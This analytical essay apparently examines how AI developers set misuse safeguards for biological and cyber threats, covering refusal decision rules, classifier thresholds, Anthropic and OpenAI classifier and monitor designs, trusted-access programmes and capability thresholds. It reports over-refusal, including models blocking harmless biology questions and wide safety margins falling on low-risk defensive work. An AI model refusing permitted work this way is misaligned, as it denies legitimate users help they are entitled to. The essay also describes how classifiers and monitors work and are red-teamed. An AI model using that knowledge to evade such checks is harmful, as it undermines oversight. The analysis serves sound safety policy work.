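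Software companies can go further and remove the weakness itself. Once a company fixes a flaw and a user installs the update, no model can help an attacker use that flaw on that machine. But the fix doesn't protect users until they receive it, and *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) examines this delay. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a wave of critical flaws disclosed in October 2026, including flaws in PHP, and believes that more people and resources have since gone into repairing software.

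Fast updates make a temporary safeguard much more valuable. Suppose a developer's safeguard delays attacks on a newly fixed flaw until open-weight models catch up. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive the fix each month, about 6% will still be vulnerable after four months and less than 1% after seven. If only a tenth receive it each month, the figures are 66% and 48%. The same safeguard would prevent most of the possible harm in the first case and much less in the second.

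### When does an outside control make a model safeguard redundant?

Suppose an attacker needs both a suitable plan for an order and a supplier willing to fill it. AI raises the chance of a suitable plan from 0.4 to 0.8, and screening lets through one harmful order in ten. The table shows the chance that the attacker obtains the material.

| | No screening | Screening |
|---|---|---|
| No model safeguard | 0.80 | 0.08 |
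| Perfect model safeguard | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The model safeguard halves the chance of acquisition in both columns, but it prevents 40 acquisitions per 100 attempts without screening and only four with screening. It refuses the same number of legitimate users either way. Better screening therefore weakens the case for refusing ordinary questions about acquisition, at least when the potential harm is limited. For a weapon that could start a pandemic, preventing four acquisitions might still justify many refusals.

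A model safeguard is fully redundant only if an outside control stops every attempt by itself. Patching comes closest to doing this. Once nearly every computer has the fix, a model that refuses to discuss the old flaw mainly hinders students and people testing whether the fix works. Developers could therefore relax some cybersecurity restrictions as updates spread.

A model's refusals and outside controls, such as the screening of orders, reinforce each other when the model could help an attacker evade those controls. Suppose that advice from a model would raise the share of harmful orders that get through screening from 10% to 30%. Refusing to give that advice would cut successful orders by two-thirds. Without screening, the same refusal would achieve nothing, because there would be no check to evade. Requests for such advice are rarely innocent, so a developer can refuse them with little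 effect on legitimate users and still answer general questions about laboratory supplies.

Safeguards at different stages can reinforce each other by using different evidence. The AI developer sees a conversation, while the supplier sees a buyer and an order. If each independently misses 30% of attackers, only 9% get past both, but more will if both trust the same claim, such as a stated university affiliation. Batalis mentions proposals for a central system that would verify life-science customers for many services. It could reveal suspicious patterns across those services and save each company some work, but it would also collect a lot of information about innocent scientists.

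Outside controls can displace attackers too. Someone who can't obtain one material may look for another or choose a different kind of attack, as terrorists did after airports installed metal detectors. A developer that relaxes its safeguards because one acquisition route is well guarded should therefore check that the alternatives are harder to use or less harmful.

### Plans that assign measures to steps

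Several groups have proposed sets of measures against biological attacks. Batalis lists policies for each step that leads to harm, whether from a deliberate attack or a laboratory accident. Batalis places model safeguards at the research-planning step, customer checks and DNA screening at acquisition, and disease surveillance as early as ideation, because people may not attempt an attack they expect to fail. Model safeguards are treated as one tool among many. The extra time and effort they impose may still deter less committed people who could get past them.

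In a RAND working paper, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure Artificial Intelligence Development*, Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2025) tried to decide which measures deserve priority. The journal version, *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), sorts proposals by the steps of creating a biological threat and rates their likely feasibility and impact. It selects seven strategies, made up of twelve measures.

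RAND published another plan in August 2026, with nine strategies. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* groups them under four aims: managing access to information, disrupting access to materials, detecting misuse and deterring attacks.

| Where the measure acts | CSET's toolkit (Batalis) | Dettman and colleagues | RAND's nine strategies (Axios) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models and data | Limits on topics, filtered training data, access controls, monitoring | Removing information from models, filters for biological design tools, rewards for finding safety flaws | Managing access to information, including sensitive biological data |
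| Materials | Tracking risky materials, checking customers, screening DNA orders | Enforcing existing protections, checking records before DNA synthesis | Disrupting access to materials |
| Detection and deterrence | Disease surveillance, tracing an agent to its source | Disease surveillance, tracing an agent to its source | Detecting misuse, public health preparedness as deterrence |

The plans agree on using several layers, as does the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). It argues that even hardened model safeguards can't be enough, partly because people can run open models without a company's oversight. This is a good reason to fund controls outside the model, but it doesn't show how much to spend on each control. Attackers may avoid several layers at once by switching tools if those layers all belong to the same AI service.

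Dettman and colleagues come closest to setting priorities, though their ratings are forecasts of how well measures would work. Five of their twelve measures involve removing information from models. This has an advantage for open-weight models, because the developer can do it before losing control of the copies. Moonshot's modest result is a reason to be cautious about how much removal would help, although biology may differ from hacking. Dettman and colleagues' proposal to check records before DNA synthesis seems a more promising way to link stages, because it could give a supplier evidence that isn't in the order itself.

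Restricting access to biological data, an approach that interests RAND, would address substitution more directly. If the most sensitive datasets were available only to vetted scientists, every company that wanted to train a model on them would face the same limit. Steph Guerra, the lead author, told Axios that open biological data and tools concern her more than those that drug companies already keep private. She proposes tiers of access so that legitimate scientists can still use the data. Restrictions could still slow research, particularly for scientists at small or little-known institutions.

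Public health preparedness, such as faster detection and treatment, would reduce the harm from a biological attack whichever model, supplier or method the attacker used, and would also help against natural outbreaks. It might lead some attackers to choose another weapon, but few other weapons could spread from person to person.

RAND also helped run a workshop in January 2026, described in *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026). Its 22 participants worked in small teams to propose measures and identify how each might fail, what it depended on and what trade-offs it would involve. Developers could usefully add displacement to that exercise by estimating, for each safeguard, what share of attackers would find a substitute and how much worse it would be.

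## How should classifiers take the stage into account?

A classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the developer decides how high that estimate must be before the model refuses. The right cut-off depends on how much harm a refusal prevents and how much it hinders a legitimate user, both of which vary with the stage of the attack.

### A rule for when to refuse

Let p be the probability that a request comes from someone who intends harm, H the expected harm that refusing such a person averts, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate user. Refusing is worthwhile when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler rule:

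odds of harm × harm averted > cost of refusing a legitimate user

The odds are the number of harmful requests for each legitimate one. The developer calculates them by multiplying the base rate for the topic by the strength of the signal, which is how many times more often attackers make this particular request than other people who ask about the topic. The harm a refusal averts is the attacker's chance of success with the model's help, times the share of that chance the refusal removes, times the damage a successful attack would do. For an attacker who can't get the help elsewhere, that share is 1 − 1/u, where u is the stage's uplift factor.

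The table applies the rule to two topics. All the inputs are invented, including a 1% chance of success with AI and damage of $100 million.

| | Early, common topic | Late, rare topic |
|---|---|---|
| Request | When a public building is busiest | Help with a specialised step in preparing a weapon |
| Odds from the base rate | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| Strength of the signal | 2 | 5 |
| Uplift factor | 1.05 | 2 |
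| Harm averted by refusing an attacker | $48,000 | $500,000 |
| Odds × harm averted | $0.10 | $2,500 |
| Cost of refusing a legitimate user | $1 | $500 |
| Decision | Answer | Refuse |

Refusing the late request is about 26,000 times as valuable, before counting the burden on users. Most of that gap comes from the base rate, which differs by a factor of 1,000. The uplift contributes a factor of about ten, and the signal only 2.5.

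Either decision can change even if the stage stays the same. If someone asks which of several buildings would be easiest to attack, and attackers ask this 1,000 times as often as other people interested in the buildings, the value of refusing rises to $48 and the model should refuse. If the developer's check of a specialist's identity and employer makes harmful intent 100 times less likely, the value of refusing the late request falls to $25 and the model should answer.

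The rule gives less guidance about the worst attacks. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. If a successful attack did $10 trillion of damage and the other inputs stayed the same, a developer following the rule would refuse even the question about when a building is busiest. The chance of success would surely be much lower for such an attack, but nobody knows how much lower. A developer worried about a pandemic can therefore justify very broad blocks, and critics can't easily prove it wrong.

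### How strict should a classifier be?

Meng and Zhang (2025), in *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment*, tested a filter at three levels of strictness on 30 harmful and 30 safe prompts. The most lenient level caught 13 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 1 safe prompt. The middle level caught 18 and wrongly flagged 2 safe prompts. The strictest caught 22 but wrongly flagged 13 safe prompts.

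Meng and Zhang set the cut-off by fixing a maximum false-alarm rate and then letting through as few harmful requests as possible. The blocking rule can help a developer choose that maximum for each topic. A stricter level is worthwhile if

odds from the base rate × harm averted ÷ cost of a refusal > extra false-alarm rate ÷ extra catch rate

The left side is 1 for the late topic in the table and about 0.05 for the early one. The right side is 0.08 for using the lenient filter instead of none, 0.2 for moving to the middle level and 2.75 for moving to the strictest. The middle level is therefore justified for the late topic, but no filter is justified for the early one. Sixty prompts are too few to set a real cut-off, but a developer could do the same calculation with its own classifier and traffic.

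### Two designs in use

Anthropic's design comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The company writes a set of rules, called a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the constitution for Claude Opus 4 separated prohibited uses, clearly permissible uses, and uses that might be permissible but were relevant to the threats the company feared. Anthropic generated example conversations of each kind and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers check both the request and the answer, and can block an answer while the model is still writing it. Sharma and colleagues found that the classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

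Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, greatly reduced the computation the system needs. They replaced the separate checks with a classifier that reads the request and answer together, since an answer may look harmless without the question. This worked better but required more computation, so they first screened traffic with a "probe", a simple formula that uses calculations the model already makes while writing and therefore adds almost no computation. The probe averages its score over neighbouring words so that a single alarming word doesn't trigger it. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system combined the two scores.

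| System | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to defeat the final system, and none found a method that got reasonably full answers to all eight test questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but the table suggests that much of that improvement came before the new design. The final system refuses slightly more often than the two designs before it, but it costs less, which is its main advantage.

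A rate of 0.05% means one refusal in 2,000 requests, but most of those requests have nothing to do with biology. If one request in 100 concerned biology and all the refusals were for those requests, the refusal rate for biology would be 5%. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The average refusal rate over all traffic can therefore be very low while biologists get the frequent refusals that *BioSecBench-Refusal* measured.

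OpenAI's monitor also has two steps. As Cunningham and colleagues describe it, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model judges whether the content is dangerous. Anthropic's first step instead checks for signs that someone is trying to bypass the safeguards.

A topic filter works well for the specialised stages of a biological attack. Few users ask about them, so the developer can examine each request closely, however innocent the wording. The filter works less well for target selection and much of logistics, because it wouldn't pass a question about a timetable, which doesn't mention biology, to the reasoning model. Adding timetables and public buildings to the filter would send the model an enormous number of ordinary questions.

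However well a classifier is designed, it offers no protection where the developer leaves it off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months.

### Which stages do the published categories cover?

In 2025, Anthropic said it wanted to stop its model from assisting with "extended, end-to-end" biological weapons work beyond what people could do without language models. Experts had told the company that such work is slow, often fails and frequently has "bottleneck steps", so Anthropic did not set out to block single facts that anyone can look up. This fits the blocking rule, because withholding an easily found fact prevents almost no harm. But to avoid encouraging attackers, the company doesn't say which steps it considers bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check whether its classifiers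 cover the right ones.

Anthropic has published much more about cybersecurity. In 2026, it listed four categories for Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models.

| Category | Main stages | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Malicious software and its delivery (acquisition); command and control, data theft and destruction (logistics); evasion | Block |
| High-risk dual-use | Exploitation (acquisition); moving through a network and keeping access (logistics) | Block until the company can better limit access to trusted users |
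| Low-risk dual-use | Reconnaissance (target selection); finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but still block a large share |
| Benign | None: fixing known flaws, analysing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

The categories follow the stages fairly closely, with target selection near the bottom and destruction at the top. Finding flaws is an exception, because Anthropic sorts these requests by uplift instead of stage. It treats them as high-risk when other widely available models couldn't find the flaw, and as low-risk when they could.

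The policy also takes into account the other parts of the blocking rule, the odds of malicious use and the potential harm. An earlier version defined prohibited activities as those "almost always used maliciously", according to Anthropic. The newer version puts more weight on harm. It describes some prohibited activities, such as testing whether an intruder could evade an alarm, as regular work for defenders, but blocks them because they could do so much damage.

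Anthropic also blocks some requests that it believes are harmless, which it calls the "safety margin", to be surer of catching the dangerous ones. The margin was wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models, and Anthropic chose a wide one again for Fable 5.1 because that model is more skilled. A wider margin makes sense when a missed request could do more harm. But much of the margin falls on low-risk work, including reconnaissance, where defenders are common and the model adds little. The margin should be narrowest for this work under the blocking rule.

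Fable's biology classifiers sort questions by subject more than by attack stage. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because it would otherwise have had to delay the release for everyone by weeks or months. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and reduced these blocks by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, test results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still don't.

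A blocked user gets an answer from Claude Opus 5, a less capable model than Fable, instead of a refusal. This inconveniences legitimate users less than a refusal would, but it also means an attacker loses only Fable's advantage over Opus. For an ideation question that both models answer well, the switch makes little difference to either group. It matters more for complex design work, where Anthropic says Fable can outperform experts.

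### Sorting by hazard

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts biology questions by how much damage the answer could help cause. Fifteen experts wrote 542 prompts in three tiers, and each tier has its own policy on access.

| Tier | Prompts | Content | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | A narrow set of the most dangerous topics | Only vetted people who test safeguards |
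| Biomedical dual-use research | 149 | Research methods with notable potential for misuse | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee the work |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology and general questions about risky subjects | Everyone |

Marshall and colleagues also recommend that developers remove the first tier's content from training data. They gave each prompt to 52 models ten times and counted a refusal as correct for the first two tiers, because the models were answering as they would for the general public. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused 5.6% of these prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4%.

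Most models answered more than 98% of the third tier, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were mainly on harmless questions close to the dangerous subjects. Anthropic's models were also more likely than others to refuse questions about concepts, whose answers would be less useful in practice. Most of the other strict models still answered over 85% of the third tier, so a developer can refuse nearly all the dangerous prompts while answering more of the third tier than Sonnet 4.6 did.

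Gemini 3.1 Pro improved between May and July 2026 without becoming much less helpful. Its refusal rate in the first two tiers rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its answer rate in the third changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter in Google's service that had produced none in May. Over the same period, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Developers therefore need to repeat such tests after release, even if they haven't announced a new model.

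*BioTIER* doesn't record the stage of an attack. Its most dangerous tier includes obtaining pathogens (acquisition), getting round DNA screening (evasion) and judging whether an engineered organism could cause a pandemic (ideation). A rule based on stages would separate these topics, even though Marshall and colleagues want the same policy for all three. It would also group each with much safer questions, such as how a laboratory orders routine supplies.

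Hazard is a better basis than stage for judging a single request, because a classifier can often recognise a dangerous subject from one message, while the stage may depend on what the person has already done. Sorting by hazard also separates dangerous requests from ordinary ones within a stage, which greatly affects the base rate.

The stage adds information that a hazard tier lacks. It helps a developer estimate whether the model's answer would change the outcome and whether a supplier or another control would still stop the attacker. It can also help connect messages, since questions from three different stages may form a plan even if each falls in a low tier. A stage label would make *BioTIER* more useful. Marshall and colleagues found that most of the models answered every time when asked about one dangerous theme, which they don't name. Closing that gap is urgent if the theme belongs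 to a bottleneck where models provide a lot of uplift, but it matters less if attackers rarely get stuck there.

The benchmark is also limited to single messages, doesn't test attempts to defeat the safeguards, and counts a wrong answer to a dangerous question the same as a useful one. Its scores measure which questions models answer, so they can't be converted into an amount of risk.

### What can a developer do instead of refusing?

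IT Brief, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's cyber categories determine whether Fable allows, monitors or blocks a request. Developers can also give a partial answer, have a person review the account, or limit help to users they have vetted.

A general answer works well for requests about ideation and enhancement, because it may be enough for a student who wants to understand a principle but lacks the working details an attacker needs. OpenAI trains its GPT-5 models to give "safe-completions", in which the model helps as far as it safely can without supplying the dangerous part. This approach is less useful for target selection, because a question about when a building opens has no dangerous details to leave out.

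Logging suits requests about target selection and everyday purchases, because the record may matter if the same person later asks about weapons. Human review makes more sense once an account has both shown a sign of intent and asked about acquisition. Refusal suits the few requests that are rarely innocent at any stage, such as those for help getting a restricted order past a supplier's checks.

Trusted access suits specialised work in acquisition and logistics, where attackers and professionals need the same help. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026, has three levels, each opening more of the attack chain to fewer people. "Defense Access" covers responding to incidents, analysing malicious software and checking whether flaws are real. "Red Team Access" adds authorised break-ins and the development of working attacks, for up to 75 people per organisation.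 "Specialized Access" covers tests of critical systems such as power grids, for up to 25 people, and Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government. Mass destruction of data, extortion and physical damage are off limits to everyone.

Biologists have waited longer for access. In August 2026, Anthropic still blocked professional biology on Fable and had only just enrolled the first participants in an access programme it was setting up with the US government. Life scientists can now apply for advanced capabilities through their own verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

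These checks burden applicants. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, even though some independent researchers develop attacks to prove that a flaw is serious. Individual applicants need a government identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks but says it is taking longer, which is too slow to help a company in the middle of a break-in.

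Checking users doesn't remove the risk, because an attacker might steal an approved user's login or get a job at an approved company. Marshall and colleagues point out that verifying intent is harder than verifying identity. By February 2026, one life sciences company could exempt up to 10,000 users from Anthropic's biological classifiers. Anthropic had begun exempting individual employees instead of whole organisations a few months earlier, which is sensible because it removes access from people who don't need it.

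### When a plan is spread over many messages

Suppose a user sends five messages on topics such as a building, a purchase and a timetable, each of a kind that attackers send ten times as often as other people. With starting odds of 1 to 1,000,000, each message alone raises the odds to 1 to 100,000. With the figures for the early topic, refusing one of these messages would be worth about $0.48, less than the $1 a refusal costs a legitimate user, so a classifier that judges each message separately would allow all five. But if the signals are independent, the five together raise the odds to 1 to 10, and stopping the user would be worth nearly $5,000.

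The signals won't be fully independent, because an event planner who asks about a building will probably ask about deliveries and timetables too. But even if the five messages together raised the odds only a thousandfold, the developer would have good reason to look more closely at the account.

The biological threat Anthropic describes seems to call for this kind of monitoring, because Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Yet Anthropic says in the same risk report that it has given less priority to monitoring conversations after the fact, because it hasn't found the results "actionable enough". It relies mainly on classifiers that act immediately.

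That choice is reasonable if most of the necessary questions look dangerous on their own. Suppose an attacker needs 24 answers and the classifier misses 80% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, the attacker has about a 0.5% chance of getting all 24. The main danger is then a single trick that gets past the classifier every time, which is why Anthropic concentrates on finding and fixing such tricks. But the calculation fails if most of the questions look innocent. Anthropic thinks its classifiers make an attack made up of such questions unlikely to succeed, but a classifier with no record of the earlier questions would have trouble recognising the plan.

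Monitoring accounts requires the developer to keep what people write. Anthropic generally requires everyone in its cyber programme to accept this, with an exception for some organisations that use it internally. Even a short retention period can deter customers. Microsoft reportedly restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers examined a 30-day retention requirement (The Initial Report, 2026). Private users also have reasons to worry, because their conversations may include medical problems, a violent partner or an unpublished discovery. A leak or an over-eager investigation could seriously harm them, and some will stop asking for help.

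Thirty days may also be too short. The international attacks that Smith studied took about three months to plan on average, so a 30-day record would cover only about a third of the planning. Keeping everything for longer would catch more plans, but it would also reduce privacy for everyone who isn't planning an attack. A developer could instead delete the text early and keep only a short label, such as the stage and the strength of the signal, for a few months. Reviewers would then have less evidence for judging a suspicious account, but a leak would reveal much less about other users.

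### What do the companies' thresholds say about stages?

AI companies also set capability thresholds above which a model needs stronger safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI won't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI says a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a "Critical" model could open new ones.

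AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's definition of a High model in cybersecurity as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of important flaws. It can therefore cross the threshold through skill at the acquisition stage alone. This definition also rightly counts a hard stage only if the model makes that stage easier.

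OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, and the company says they must robustly prevent malicious use. Classifiers that check only customers' requests can't meet the requirement for safeguards during development.

For biology, OpenAI's High threshold is meaningful help that enables novices to "create known biological or chemical threats", which covers acquisition and production but doesn't mention release. Anthropic's threshold includes release, but its 2025 report words the threshold in two ways. One is significant help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with one stage would be enough. The other, which the company's 2026 risk report also uses, is help to "create/obtain and deploy" one, so the model would have to help someone get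 through the whole chain. Most published tests cover single stages, so they fit the first wording better.

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm, and Anthropic took the same approach with Claude Opus 4. This caution is sensible when tests leave out whole stages of an attack, although it also burdens legitimate users.

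Which stages matter also depends on which attackers the safeguards are meant to stop. Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices, according to a news report by WDBO. The company now treats several of its models as able to help novices significantly, so its assessments focus on whether a model can replace or speed up experts, as MCNAIR noted in a review of one of them. Experts are more likely to want help with ideas and design, so a classifier built for novices may monitor the wrong stages.

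Companies also disagree about what to compare a model with. OpenAI's biological threshold compares it with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways round its cyber safeguards uses the tools attackers have at the time. On that scale, Anthropic would have rated help with finding one famous software flaw as serious in 2021 but gives it no weight today, because every scanner now detects it. Comparing a model with current tools fits the blocking rule better. But if every developer did this, each could point to the others' models as a reason to relax its own safeguards. Using a fixed date prevents that, though it may keep some restrictions in place after they no longer do much good.
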